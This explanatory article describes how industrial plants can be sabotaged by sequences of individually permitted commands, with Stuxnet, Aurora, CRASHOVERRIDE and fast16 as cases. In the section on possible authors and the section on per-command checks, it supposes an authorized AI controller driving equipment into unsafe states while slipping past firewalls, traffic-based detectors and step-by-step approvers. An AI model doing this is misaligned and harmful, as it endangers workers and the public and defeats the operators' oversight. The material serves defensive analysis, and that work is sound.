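# Sabotage of physical processes through sequences of individually harmless commands

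## What does it mean to sabotage a machine with harmless commands?

Sabotage through individually harmless commands means damaging a machine or industrial plant without giving it any instruction that looks wrong. Each command stays within the limits for its type, but the commands together cause damage through their sum, order, timing or the mix of conditions they leave behind. Security researchers have described such sequences for more than a decade, mostly for waterworks, pipelines and power networks. The same concern applies to any AI system that operators allow to run physical equipment, because it constantly issues ordinary commands.

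### The parts of a controlled plant

Control engineers use the word *plant* for the physical process or machine they are controlling, such as a tank, a reactor, a power network or a robot arm. *Operational technology* means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the basic unit of such a system is the control loop. A sensor measures some physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, called the *setpoint*, and works out a correction. Actuators such as valves, breakers and motors carry out the correction. The sensor then measures the plant's response and sends the result back to the controller, which is called *feedback*, and the loop repeats.

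In an invented example, a water tank has a setpoint of 60 degrees. When the sensor reports 58, the controller opens the heating valve a little further, and when the reading passes 60, it closes the valve again. A person or another computer supplies only the number 60 and the controller adjusts the valve, so a very short command can start a lot of physical work.

In many plants the controller is a *programmable logic controller* (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and motors in a repeating cycle. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on PLC programs, uses traffic lights as an example. The PLC checks whether a pedestrian has pressed the button, runs its program, and turns the green light on or off.

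Operators follow all this on a screen, the human-machine interface, where they can also change setpoints and other parameters. A supervisory controller often sits above the individual loops, collecting readings from the PLCs and sending them new setpoints. When the equipment is spread over a wide area, as in a water network, engineers call the arrangement SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds. Hazardous plants may add a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the plant to a safe condition when a reading crosses a limit.

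### The definition

The *plant state* is the set of physical quantities that, with the coming commands, determine what the plant does next. For the water tank these would include the level and the temperature. Lanotte, Merro and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Version)*, give the usual mathematical form, in which time advances in steps numbered k:

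xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B uₖ + wₖ

yₖ = C xₖ + eₖ

In these equations, x is the plant state, u is the command that reaches the actuators, and y is the set of sensor readings. The matrices A, B and C describe the plant and its sensors, w represents disturbances, and e is measurement error. In the first line, the next state depends on both the present state and the command. The second line shows that controllers and operators have only the sensor readings and can't observe the state directly.

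In sabotage through individually harmless commands, a plant starts outside the *unsafe region*, the set of plant states in which damage, injury or release can occur. It receives a series of commands u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, all of which pass a *per-command check*, which accepts or rejects a command by looking at that command alone. The trajectory, meaning the course of plant states over time, still enters the unsafe region, as whoever or whatever issued the commands intended.

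"Harmless" in this definition means only that the command passes the check. A stricter check would catch more sequences, but rejecting every command to prevent this kind of sabotage would also stop a waterworks from delivering water. A list of commands that are harmless everywhere is unlikely to exist, because a command's safety can depend on context. In *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a method of finding hazards in complex systems, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard "in a particular context". Their example is thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in the air. They also stress that accidents can arise among components that have not failed and that all meet their requirements.

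### Four ways to reach the unsafe region

The simplest form of this sabotage is accumulation. If someone adds a book to a shelf every week, the shelf eventually collapses under the combined weight, even though no single book is too heavy for it.

The equation above shows when this works. Reduce the plant to one variable, leave out the disturbances, and write the state after three commands:

x₃ = a³x₀ + b(a²u₀ + a u₁ + u₂)

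The formula still contains all three commands. If a equals 1, as for a tank that keeps whatever flows in, their effects add up, and enough small commands will reach any level. If a equals one half, the effect of each command halves at every step, and repeating the same command forever yields at most twice its first effect. Plants of the second kind are much harder to push far with small commands. But many commands change a setpoint, which the controller stores. Twenty commands that each raise the setpoint by one degree raise it by twenty degrees in total, however quickly the plant settles after each change.

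An attacker can also cause harm by changing the order or timing of harmless commands. A traffic-light controller gives the main road and the side road green lights in turn hundreds of times a day. Giving the side road a green light is safe only if the main road has turned red first and the last cars have had time to clear the junction. *Bridging Both Worlds in Semantics and Time* (2023), a study of how to detect attacks on industrial processes, gives a similar example from the dosing of chemicals into water. The intake and supply valves open in the normal order, but the interval between them is too short for the level control to regulate the volume.

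The standard example of bad timing is water hammer, the pressure surge that follows when a valve abruptly stops the flow of water. *Modeling Message Sequences for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Caselli, Zambon and colleagues, 2015) cites a US presidential commission's scenario in which an attacker opens and closes the major valves of a water network too rapidly and breaks several mains at once. The moment of an attack can matter as much as its speed. Lanotte and colleagues note that a plant may tolerate a disturbance at one time but suffer badly from the same one when the variable under attack is near a peak.

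Commands that set different variables can cause harm in combination, regardless of their order. A heater, a kettle and a hair dryer can each run safely from the same extension lead, but running all three at once may melt it. Similarly, every variable in a plant can be within its own permitted range while the combination of values is unsafe.

A common example is a pipe carrying high-pressure steam, with one valve that lets steam in and another that lets it out. An attacker opens the inlet fully and closes the outlet. The order of the two commands seems not to matter, since pressure builds whenever the inlet is open and the outlet is closed. Yet Caselli and colleagues, who call the commands "perfectly legal when considered individually", blame the critical state on their wrong sequence. *Temporal Phase Shifts in SCADA Networks* (Markman, Wool and Cardenas, 2018) gives the same example and also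 refers to an abnormal order. A monitor that checks only whether messages arrive in the correct order could miss a dangerous combination that checking both valve positions would reveal.

There is also damage that no instrument measures. A paper clip survives being bent once and looks much the same after ten bends, and then it snaps. In the equations, wear is part of the plant state x, but it does not appear directly in y because no sensor reads it. Leveson and Thomas describe a tank with moisture inside. Corrosion weakens the metal until the tank ruptures at an operating pressure that a sound tank would presumably have withstood.

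The time it takes to wear out a machine varies widely. Lanotte and colleagues give rough figures of minutes for a chemical reactor to rupture, hours to burn out a motor, and days to destroy centrifuges. The last figure refers to Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged uranium enrichment in Iran. A sequence of commands aimed at wear can therefore be slow, and it can keep every reading in its normal range for most of that time.

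These four ways overlap in practice. Slowly raising one setpoint may be safe until someone lowers another, and the two changes together may shorten a pump's life.

### What it is not

A single harmful command is a different and easier problem. *Bridging Both Worlds in Semantics and Time* analyses the 2021 incident at the Oldsmar waterworks in Florida, which it treats as an attack. In that incident, a change to the process parameters called for more chemical than the calibrated setpoint allowed. The change came through the plant's normal control tools, so software that looks for malicious programs had little to find. But the value itself was wrong, and checking each command against a maximum dose would have rejected it.

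Falsifying sensor readings is also a separate kind of attack, although it may accompany a harmful sequence. Lanotte and colleagues distinguish attacks that replace the readings y from attacks that drop or replace the commands u. Someone who falsifies readings can cause an uncompromised controller to do the damage, or can hide damage already under way. Harmless-looking commands can move the plant towards the unsafe region even when all the sensor readings are accurate.

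Sabotage is hardest to distinguish from accident. On 10 June 2008, operators at a Goodyear synthetic rubber plant in Texas closed a valve so that maintenance workers could replace a burst safety disk on a heat exchanger, a vessel in which pressurised ammonia cooled the chemicals flowing through it. The US Chemical Safety Board's case study *Heat exchanger rupture and ammonia release in Houston, Texas* (2011) reconstructs what followed. The closed valve cut the vessel off from its relief valve, but an automatic pressure control valve still protected it. The workers finished at about 4:30 pm, and nobody reopened the valve. The next morning, another operator closed a second valve, which cut off the pressure control as well, and ran steam through the piping to clean it. The steam heated the trapped ammonia, and at about 7:30 the vessel burst. One worker died and six were injured.

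The operator who started the steam did not know that the first valve was still shut, because the information had not passed properly from one shift to the next (Department of Energy, 2011). The case does not perfectly fit the definition. Procedure called for reopening the first valve, so one of the causes was a missing command, which a check on commands cannot examine. But closing a valve for a repair and steaming out a pipe are both ordinary work. CSB's *Williams Geismar Case Study* (2016) describes a similar accident that killed two employees at a Louisiana plant in 2013, when non-routine work introduced heat to an offline vessel that was isolated from its pressure relief device.

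If someone had caused the Goodyear events on purpose, the valves, steam and ammonia would have behaved the same way, so pressure readings could not have shown the intent. Markman and colleagues say that their detector, which learns the normal pattern of messages on a control network, does not distinguish malicious events from faults. An operator trying to stop a rupture does not need to know which it is, since the remedy in the first minutes may well be the same. The distinction matters afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to retrain the staff, call the police or take a controller out of service.

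Safety engineers' categories of hazardous control actions cover both accidents and sabotage, because they don't mention motive. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) includes "potentially safe" commands that come too early or too late, and actions that stop too soon or last too long. It lists commands that are unsafe in themselves and necessary commands that nobody gives as separate categories.

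### Three possible authors

The security literature usually assumes that an intruder sends the commands. Markman and colleagues assume an adversary who has taken over the SCADA server or the operator's screen, knows the plant well enough to cause physical damage, and sends messages to field devices. Caselli and colleagues point out that such a person can use the same control messages as the legitimate operators. But the intruder first has to break in, and each step of the break-in gives the defender a chance to notice.

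An insider, such as an employee or contractor, skips most of those steps because he already has an account and a reason to be at the controls. He may also know which pump is old. The defender can then look only for unusual behaviour, such as a login at a strange hour or a setpoint change outside the person's usual duties.

The remaining author is an AI controller to which the plant's owners have given authority. It would naturally fill the supervisory role in NIST's description, receiving readings from the plant and sending setpoints to the PLCs. It could produce a destructive sequence because training gave it goals its developers did not intend, or because someone planted instructions in the material it reads. It could also wear out a compressor while trying to raise output, which would be an accident in the sense above, however bad the result.

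An AI controller does not need to break in, because it is already authorized to send commands. Firewalls and passwords are designed to keep out unauthorized parties, so they do not stop it. Its commands arrive by the normal route, from the expected machine, in the correct format and at the usual hours. A detector that learns what normal traffic looks like would also have difficulty, because that traffic consists largely of the AI system's own commands. *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Leveson, 2020) makes the general argument that security must broaden its focus beyond protecting information and keeping intruders out.

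Defending against an AI controller is easier in one respect, because its owners choose the channel its commands pass through, whereas an intruder may inject messages at an unmonitored point on the network. The owners can record every command, require approval for some, limit which setpoints the system may change, and withdraw its authority. How useful these controls are depends on whether anyone can recognise a dangerous sequence when each command in it looks harmless.

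## Has it happened?

No publicly known attack fits the definition exactly. The closest is an early version of Stuxnet, which closed ordinary valves on Iranian uranium centrifuges but also hid the results from the operators. Other famous cases fit less well. For example, the Aurora generator test had no attacker, and fast16 never sent a command to a machine.

### Stuxnet and the valves

Stuxnet attacked the enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed. For *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the security analyst Ralph Langner (2013) studied Stuxnet's code alongside photographs and film of the plant. He describes an older attack that raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges and a later one that changed the speed of their rotors.

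The pressure attack relied on the centrifuges being unreliable. Iran used an obsolete design that often broke, so commands to isolate a centrifuge were routine at Natanz. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the shared pipes and technicians replaced it while the rest kept running. Control-room screens showed each isolated centrifuge as a grey dot, and Langner found grey dots in official press photographs from 2008.

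Isolating many centrifuges at once is dangerous because gas keeps flowing in and has fewer places to go. Each group of centrifuges at the plant had an exhaust valve to let out excess gas. According to Langner, the malware isolated a large share of the machines, including those through which gas normally left, while the supply stayed open and the exhaust valves stayed shut. The pressure then rose in the centrifuges that were still connected.

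This is harm by combination, like the steam pipe with its inlet open and its outlet closed, and probably also harm by wear. The malware monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped before it caused a catastrophe, so Langner thinks the attackers wanted to strain the rotors and make them break early, perhaps long after the attack had ended. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* adds that the malware appears to exploit the plant's own emergency system, so anyone who inspected a single isolation command would have taken it for a safety measure.

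The attack on the exhaust valves fits the definition less well. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the malware kept them shut by corrupting the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that any pressure looked normal to the controllers. No plant has a legitimate reason to calibrate its sensors that way, and a sensible check would have rejected the change. Analysts also disagree about what some of the valves were for. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by the security company Symantec, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues describe a set of "auxiliary valves" that control the flow of gas into and out of each group. The Langner Group replies that the first fifteen were relief valves for excess pressure. If so, the malware took away the plant's way of relieving pressure, as the closed valve did at the Goodyear heat exchanger.

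The malware also sat inside the PLC, between the plant's own program and the valves, so its commands didn't pass through any channel where someone might have checked them. During an attack the plant's program kept running, but its instructions no longer reached anything. Before each attack the malware recorded a short stretch of normal sensor readings, then played them back in a loop to the program and the control room. McDonald and colleagues found the same recording and replay.

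The commands were individually harmless, and the malware also hid them. Most of the isolation commands would probably have passed a per-command check even if the malware had sent them openly. But the rising pressure would still have revealed the attack, which is presumably why the attackers went to so much trouble to replace the readings.

### Stuxnet and the rotors

The later attack was simpler. It sometimes drove the rotors well above their normal speed, and at other times slowed them almost to a stop and then brought them back up.

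Stuxnet's commands to drive rotors too fast were hidden, but each was harmful on its own. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* calls this "risky operation" that the control system's safety features existed to prevent, and explains that the malware switched those features off. A simple speed limit enforced somewhere the malware could not reach would have stopped it.

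Slowing the rotors comes closer to the definition. Centrifuges routinely slow down when the plant takes them out of service. But Langner explains that these rotors run above certain critical speeds at which they vibrate, and that they can break each time they pass through one, so repeated slowdowns add to the risk. Slowing a whole cascade of centrifuges during production was far from routine, however. Langner thinks the staff could have heard it if they had taken off their ear protection.

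The two main analyses disagree about how the malware hid this second attack. Langner insists that only the pressure attack replayed recorded readings. He says the rotor attack suspended the plant's program, so the displays froze at their last values, which looked normal because rotor speed rarely changes. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* says the malware recorded the normal operating frequencies and played them back to the monitoring software. Either way, the operators would have seen normal numbers. The dossier also says the malware blocked part of the plant's original program. If that part handled emergency shutdowns, operators who noticed something wrong could not have stopped the machines safely.

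The amount of damage is even less certain. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, the Institute for Science and International Security judges that more centrifuges broke than expected and that Stuxnet could have been the cause, though it concedes that this model often broke anyway. Langner calls the outcome unclear because nobody has published how many controllers the malware infected. McDonald and colleagues are unsure whether the pressure attack worked at all, and they think the later change of method suggests that the attackers were not fully satisfied with it.

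Langner argues that the attackers never wanted to destroy the centrifuges en masse. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in store. He estimates that Stuxnet delayed the programme by two years, and that destroying every working machine at once would have delayed it no longer. Constant unexplained breakdowns also had the advantage of making the engineers doubt their own competence. This is plausible, but an attack that did less damage than intended would leave much the same evidence as a deliberately mild one. Langner acknowledges that the pressure attack may have achieved nothing.

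### Breakers that open and close

The clearest demonstration of harm by timing was the Aurora test, a 2007 experiment for the US Department of Homeland Security. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing a circuit breaker.

A generator that supplies a grid has to turn in step with it. When a breaker disconnects the generator, the machine drifts out of step, and if the breaker closes before they are back in step, the grid violently pulls the heavy rotor into line. Video of the Aurora test shows the generator shaking and giving off smoke.

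Operators routinely open and close breakers on a power network, so a check that examines only the command "close" has no basis for blocking it. It could block a harmful one if it also measured whether the generator and the grid were in step. Aurora therefore fits the timing category very well, though wear also contributed, since the damage built up over several reconnections. But the researchers owned the generator and chose the conditions. The test proved that this kind of attack can physically damage a generator, but left open whether an intruder could carry it out in a real power station.

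In December 2016, attackers used malware called CRASHOVERRIDE to cut the power at a substation in Kyiv, Ukraine. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), by Joe Slowik, a researcher at the security company Dragos, describes it as the first publicly known malware to target an electric grid, but calls the attack's direct effects "rather unimpressive". The blackout was brief, whereas a less automated attack on Ukraine's grid in 2015 had caused outages of up to six hours.

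Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a summary of Slowik's later reassessment, treats the blackout as a precursor to something more ambitious. SecurityWeek reports that he believed the attackers hoped for wider outages and physical destruction. The malware had also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment when electrical conditions become dangerous. The danger would have come when the operators restored the power, because they would have been reconnecting equipment without the protection they thought they had.

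If Slowik is right, the attack depended on the order of the commands, and the utility's own staff would have given the final ones. Like the Goodyear operator who turned on the steam, they would not have intended the damage. The definition doesn't quite allow for this, since it assumes that whoever issues the commands does intend it.

The case fits badly in other ways too. The malware tried to disable the relays with a denial-of-service attack, which is hardly a harmless command. As Dragos acknowledges, this step also failed, so Slowik had to infer the attackers' aim from code that didn't work. They may have wanted only to slow down the recovery, which was the purpose of another part of the malware that deleted files. Slowik's reading explains why the attackers would target the relays, but it remains a reconstruction.

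### Sabotaging the calculations

The malware fast16 is an example of similarly subtle sabotage aimed at computer models. It altered engineering software as the computer loaded it, so that the software produced wrong results. *fast16* (2026), by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, is the first public analysis and dates the malware's core components to 2005. SentinelLABS found the closest matches for the targeted software in programs for crash testing, structural analysis and water modelling.

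Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed two simulation programs as targets and concluded that the tampering began only during simulations of the kind that nuclear weapon designers run. The malware contained changes for up to ten versions of the programs, which suggests that the attackers kept up with their victims' software updates for years.

It also spread to other computers in the same facility. SentinelLABS points out that repeating a calculation on a second machine would normally expose a false result, but not if that machine is infected too.

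The two companies give different impressions of how subtle the errors were. SentinelLABS describes "small but systematic errors". Symantec found that some outputs fell to a small fraction of their true value, although parts of the code introduced the reduction gradually. It thinks an expert might have noticed inconsistencies. It also points out that one set of changes, for an older version of the software, seems to have been made after the set for a newer version. Users may have gone back to the older version when their results looked odd, and the attackers may then have targeted that version too.

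Fast16 doesn't meet the definition because it sent no commands to a plant. Any physical harm would have come later, when people built something from the wrong numbers. But engineers also use simulations to decide which commands are safe for a plant, and a corrupted simulation could make a dangerous command look safe.

### The crude attacks of 2026

Most recent attacks on industrial equipment are much simpler. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* describes one at an Israeli food producer, which the security company Kaspersky included in its roundup of incidents in the second quarter of 2026. An intruder switched valves in the refrigeration system to manual control and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. The replacements did not match the originals, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the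 system.

This attack was crude, but it fits the definition better than fast16 does. Technicians have good reasons to put a valve in manual mode, and valves open in normal operation. The damage came from leaving them open while the compressors were running, so it depended on how the commands were combined and how long they stayed in effect. But the intruder also changed the controller's credentials and locked the operators out, so nobody could have mistaken the attack for normal work for long. There is no sign that the plant checked its commands, so the case can't show that a check would have missed them.

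The ZionSiphon malware did no damage. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malware, analysed by the security company Darktrace, was aimed at chlorine and pressure controls in Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. Help Net Security explains that an error in the code that identifies a target made the malware delete itself. The function meant to raise the chlorine level only added text to a configuration file.

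Sivesind (2026) reports in *ZionSiphon* that Darktrace calls the sample potentially a "developmental build", so it may be unfinished. A working version would probably have given a single harmful command, as in the Oldsmar incident.

### Is it know-how that attackers lack?

Kaspersky's researchers call many modern attempts on industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security says this is because knowledge of the physical process is the "scarce ingredient". Almost anyone can send a command to a poorly protected controller, but knowing which command will destroy a compressor takes an understanding of refrigeration that most attackers have never had time to acquire.

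Some evidence suggests that access is not the main obstacle. Cato Networks, a security company, counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices between September and November 2025, according to Help Net Security. All the attempts to change anything on those devices came from a single machine. US agencies have also been tracking a group that connects to exposed controllers with the manufacturers' own configuration software, so it doesn't need to exploit a flaw.

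Stuxnet shows how much knowledge a subtle attack can require. Langner concludes that the attackers must have tested it on a working copy of a centrifuge cascade filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond differently. The knowledge could also go out of date, as Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each cascade, which would have made the pressure attack useless. A sequence of harmless commands probably requires more of this knowledge than a crude attack, because the attacker has to predict how the plant will respond over time while staying within every limit.

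The contrast between the two Israeli cases is weaker evidence than it seems. ZionSiphon deleted itself because of a programming mistake, before any knowledge of water treatment could matter. Help Net Security infers from the result at the food plant that the intruder understood refrigeration, but an intruder who forces open whatever valves he can find will sometimes destroy a compressor by luck. Attackers may also hold back for other reasons. Criminals can make money from ransomware without breaking machinery, and governments with the necessary skills may be saving them for a war.

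Langner did not expect attackers' lack of expertise to protect plants for long. He argued in 2013 that copying Stuxnet's methods would not take the resources of a state, because ordinary power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment from a handful of suppliers. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds* quotes his warning that experts could package their methods into simple tools, after which the skill an attacker needs would "drop dramatically". If such tools exist, whoever wrote ZionSiphon does not seem to have had them. Help Net Security expects AI models to supply the missing expertise, citing an intruder at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, who learned from a model that an industrial gateway on the network was worth attacking.

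Even if the need to understand the plant has kept outsiders away, it does not protect against an insider or an AI controller, because both must understand the plant to do their work.

### Cases nobody has found

The public record is a poor guide to how often this kind of sabotage happens, because the subtlest attacks are the least likely to appear in it. In November 2007 someone submitted the early version of Stuxnet to a public malware-scanning service, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Langner thinks it might never have been discovered without the later version, which was much easier to notice. Even after the later version was found, Symantec's dossier wrongly described the remains of the pressure attack as unfinished code, and the error became clear only when the older version was recovered. McDonald and colleagues write that more versions existed and have not been recovered.

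Similarly, someone uploaded fast16's main program to the same kind of service nearly a decade before SentinelLABS explained it. In 2026, only one antivirus engine flagged the file, with limited confidence. SentinelLABS suspects that other important sabotage tools remain unrecognised in old collections.

Sabotage through wear is especially easy to overlook. When a machine that often breaks down fails again, the owner usually orders a new part rather than calling in a security company. Owners who find sabotage may prefer not to disclose it.

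None of this shows that there are many hidden cases. An attack may be missing from the record because it was kept secret or because it never took place. Publicity can also exaggerate the danger. Sivesind describes ZionSiphon as "a chilling look at the future", although the malware deleted itself before doing anything.

The record may also miss sabotage done with a plant's normal tools and a valid account, a gap that matters more for insiders and AI controllers. Investigators reconstructed Stuxnet, CRASHOVERRIDE and fast16 from malicious code, and the intruder at the food plant locked people out of their own system. Sabotage with normal tools would leave no malware to analyse, and the only evidence might be a log of ordinary commands, if the plant kept one.

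## Why does a check on each command miss the attack?

A plant can check every command before carrying it out and still miss this kind of sabotage. Whether a command is safe often depends on the state of the plant, and the command usually contains little or no information about that state.

### The same command in two states

Turning on a tap is harmless when the bath is empty, but it floods the floor when the bath is full. Suppose someone in another room must approve each request to turn on the tap, and he hears only the request. If he approves every request, the floor will eventually flood, but refusing them all would mean nobody could take a bath.

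Let f(x, u) be the state a plant enters when it receives command u in state x. Suppose f(x, u) is safe for one state x, but f(x′, u) is unsafe for another state x′. A per-command check depends only on u, so it gives the same result in both states. If it accepts u, it lets the plant enter an unsafe state from x′. If it rejects u, it blocks a legitimate command in x.

Randomizing the check doesn't help. A check that accepts u with probability p misses the dangerous case with probability p and blocks the harmless one with probability 1 − p. The two error rates always add to one, as they would if the check ignored the command and tossed a coin. The plant's engineers can lower one rate by raising the other, but they can't lower both without giving the check more information.

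The argument applies only to commands whose safety depends on the state. If a tank were unsafe only above 90 degrees and always settled exactly at its setpoint, a maximum setpoint of 90 would stop every dangerous command. But many hazards are less simple. *A Formal Approach to Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Lanotte, Merro and colleagues, 2016) models an engine whose temperature rises by about one degree per time step when its cooling is off and falls by about one when it is on. A second variable, stress, counts how many consecutive steps the engine has spent above a certain temperature, and the engine becomes unsafe when the count reaches five. Switching off the cooling is harmless when the engine is cold, but can bring the count to five if the engine has already been hot for several steps.

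### An invented vessel

In this invented example, a controller can set a vessel's temperature T between 40 and 90 °C and its level L between 20 and 90%. No single change to either setpoint may exceed 3 units. The vessel is unsafe when T/100 + L/100 exceeds 1.5, because a hot, full vessel leaves its contents too little room to expand. For simplicity, the vessel always reaches each setpoint before the next command arrives.

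The vessel starts at 60 °C and 50%, and the controller then repeatedly raises both setpoints by 2.

| Pair of commands | T (°C) | L (%) | T/100 + L/100 | Range and step checks | Vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 50 | 1.10 | – | Safe |
| 1 | 62 | 52 | 1.14 | Pass | Safe |
| 5 | 70 | 60 | 1.30 | Pass | Safe |
| 10 | 80 | 70 | 1.50 | Pass | Safe, at the limit |
| 11 | 82 | 72 | 1.54 | Pass | Unsafe |

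The eleventh pair of commands makes the vessel unsafe, although temperature and level are both still well inside their ranges and neither has moved by more than 2 units at a time. The eleventh pair differs from the tenth only in the vessel's temperature and level when the commands arrive.

These checks go slightly beyond the strict definition, because enforcing the step limit requires storing the previous setpoint for the same variable. That doesn't help, because the check still doesn't take the other variable into account. Raising the temperature from 80 to 82 °C is safe when the level is 50%, where the sum is 1.32, but dangerous when the level is 70%, where the sum is 1.52.

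### Would tighter limits help?

Allowing only smaller steps would delay the attack but would not prevent it on its own. If no change may exceed 0.5 units, the vessel becomes unsafe at the forty-first pair of commands instead of the eleventh. The extra time is useful if someone is watching the vessel by other means. The limit also slows down operators, who would need 50 commands instead of 9 to cool the vessel from 85 to 60 °C.

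Narrower ranges can prevent the crossing, but they block useful work. If the check tests temperature and level separately, any permitted temperature can occur with any permitted level. The vessel is safe only if the highest permitted temperature and the highest permitted level are safe together, so the two maximums can add up to no more than 150. The least restrictive maximums are 85 °C and 65%, and even these rule out about a third of the safe combinations.

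Some of those combinations may be essential. Suppose start-up requires filling the vessel to 90% at 45 °C, and a later stage requires heating it to 90 °C at a level of 50%. Both conditions are safe, with sums of 1.35 and 1.40, but the narrower ranges forbid them. The engineers could write one set of ranges for start-up and another for production, but the check would then require information about the plant state, namely which stage the vessel had reached. An attacker could also cause trouble by announcing the wrong stage.

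A better repair is to make the controller send both setpoints in a single command, so that a check can reject any pair whose sum exceeds 1.5. This would work perfectly for this vessel, because the command contains everything that matters and the vessel's state always matches it. But the state of real equipment can differ from what was commanded. A heater takes time to warm its contents, someone may have closed a valve by hand, and the setpoints don't include how worn a pump is. A check on the command alone then lacks information it needs.

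### Would it help to have someone approve each command?

Replacing the automatic check with a person or a language model doesn't solve the problem if the approver sees only the command. The approver might know that a hot, full vessel is dangerous, but the request "raise temperature setpoint from 80 to 82" doesn't include the vessel's level. Like the automatic check, the approver has to give the same answer whether the level is 50% or 70%.

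A written justification from the controller might not help either. "Raising the temperature to speed up the reaction" could be true of all eleven increases. If the controller is under suspicion, the approver also can't rely on its account of what the rest of the plant is doing.

In practice, people rarely judge a command in isolation. An experienced operator would probably remember approving ten similar requests that morning and might look at the level gauge before approving another. Those habits could well prevent damage to the vessel, because they draw on the plant's history and current state, which a check on single commands leaves out. A language model that starts afresh with each request has no memory of the earlier ones unless the plant's software supplies it.

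*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) reports tests on software agents in which a language-model judge shown one step at a time caught 52.6% of violations, while a monitor that tracked the agent's accumulated state caught 94.7%. However, the rules that drove the monitor also defined the violations.

### Early statements of the problem

Security researchers described this gap in industrial systems before Stuxnet became famous. In *State-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems for SCADA Protocols*, published in the proceedings of a 2009 workshop, Carcano, Fovino and colleagues (2010) proposed a new kind of attack detector. They used the term "complex attack" for a set of commands that are "licit when considered in isolation" but interfere with the correct behaviour of the system. In a related design for an industrial firewall, Nai Fovino, Carcano and Masera (2010) added a condition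 essential to the argument, that such commands do their damage when the system executes them "in particular operating states".

The same group, Nai Fovino, Masera and colleagues, used the steam pipe example in *Distributed Intrusion Detection System for SCADA Protocols* (2010), five years before Caselli and colleagues did. They point out that the attack on the pipe takes only two commands, but real sequences are generally long and complex, which makes it very difficult to write rules in advance that recognise each harmful one.

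The invented vessel shows how quickly such a list would grow. If the controller raises one setpoint at a time, always by 2 units, the vessel becomes unsafe at the twenty-first command. The controller could give those twenty-one commands in more than two million orders without leaving either range. That count excludes steps of other sizes and sequences that sometimes lower a setpoint. Yet all these sequences end in an unsafe region that a single line of arithmetic can describe. For the same reason, Nai Fovino and colleagues decided to look for dangerous plant states, which they called critical states, instead of dangerous sequences.

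In his doctoral thesis, Carcano gives a richer example, a simplified nuclear reactor in which a pump sends cold water into the vessel. When the water is too hot, a slow pump is dangerous because it can't cool the water. When the pressure is low and the heater is off, a fast pump is dangerous because it brings in too much cold water. A minimum pump speed strict enough for the first case could force the pump to run too fast in the second, and a maximum chosen for the second could prevent it from cooling the vessel in the first. The right speed depends on the temperature and the pressure, which a command that sets the pump speed doesn't include.

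Carcano also tested a check that verifies where each command came from. He modified Modbus, a common protocol for sending commands to PLCs, so that every message carries a digital signature and a time stamp. This protects against forged, altered or replayed commands, and in his tests it added one or two milliseconds to each exchange. But he acknowledges that it does not help when an attacker takes over the master station, the computer that legitimately sends the commands. The attacker's commands then carry genuine signatures, as would those of an insider or an AI controller.

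Caselli and colleagues later called attacks that use misplaced messages instead of malformed ones "sequence attacks". They sort these attacks by whether the order or the timing is wrong, and by whether the target is the physical process or the device that controls it. Their steam pipe and water hammer examples concern the process. The attacks on devices show that the PLC has a state of its own, which a check on single messages also ignores. In laboratory tests, some PLCs crashed when a valid message arrived at the wrong point in a routine procedure. Others failed because too many valid but demanding requests kept them from finishing their control cycle on time.

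Caselli and colleagues add that detectors on ordinary computer networks generally look for unusual messages and rarely check sequences. According to Carcano, detectors that compare each message with known attack patterns, called signatures, process each request without any memory of earlier ones, so they can miss an attack made up of several events if no single event clearly reveals it.

### What single checks do well

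Limits on single commands are still worth keeping. A range check immediately rejects a command to set the invented vessel to 200 °C, and it needs no model of the plant or its chemistry. A fixed maximum also doesn't depend on sensor readings, so an attacker can't get a forbidden temperature accepted by falsifying the level gauge. Checks that take the plant state into account lose some of that protection, because they depend on readings that an attacker may be able to falsify.

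Simple rules also catch a lot of clumsy behaviour on the network. Nai Fovino and colleagues describe a published set of rules for Modbus that recognises unauthorised uses of the protocol, protocol errors and attempts to scan the network. They say a detector with these rules could identify primitive attacks in which a single malicious packet or a rarely used command reveals the intruder. Such a detector is useful because most recent attacks on industrial equipment have been crude.

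These checks are also fast. On a test network modelled on a gas power plant, Nai Fovino and colleagues gave their prototype 2,000 rules for single messages and sent it increasing amounts of traffic. It raised every alert they expected, up to 176,000 in the heaviest test. This shows that the software could keep up with the traffic, but not that the rules would catch a real attacker. In Carcano's later tests, checking a message against 2,000 such rules took about 0.2 milliseconds on average.

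Speed is little reason to check only individual commands, however. Carcano also measured 2,000 rules about the state of the plant, each with two conditions, and checking them took about 0.8 milliseconds. That is four times as long as checking individual commands, but still very little time for a vessel that needs minutes to warm up. Writing the rules is harder, because someone has to work out which combinations of temperature, pressure and pump speed are dangerous before a computer can check for them.

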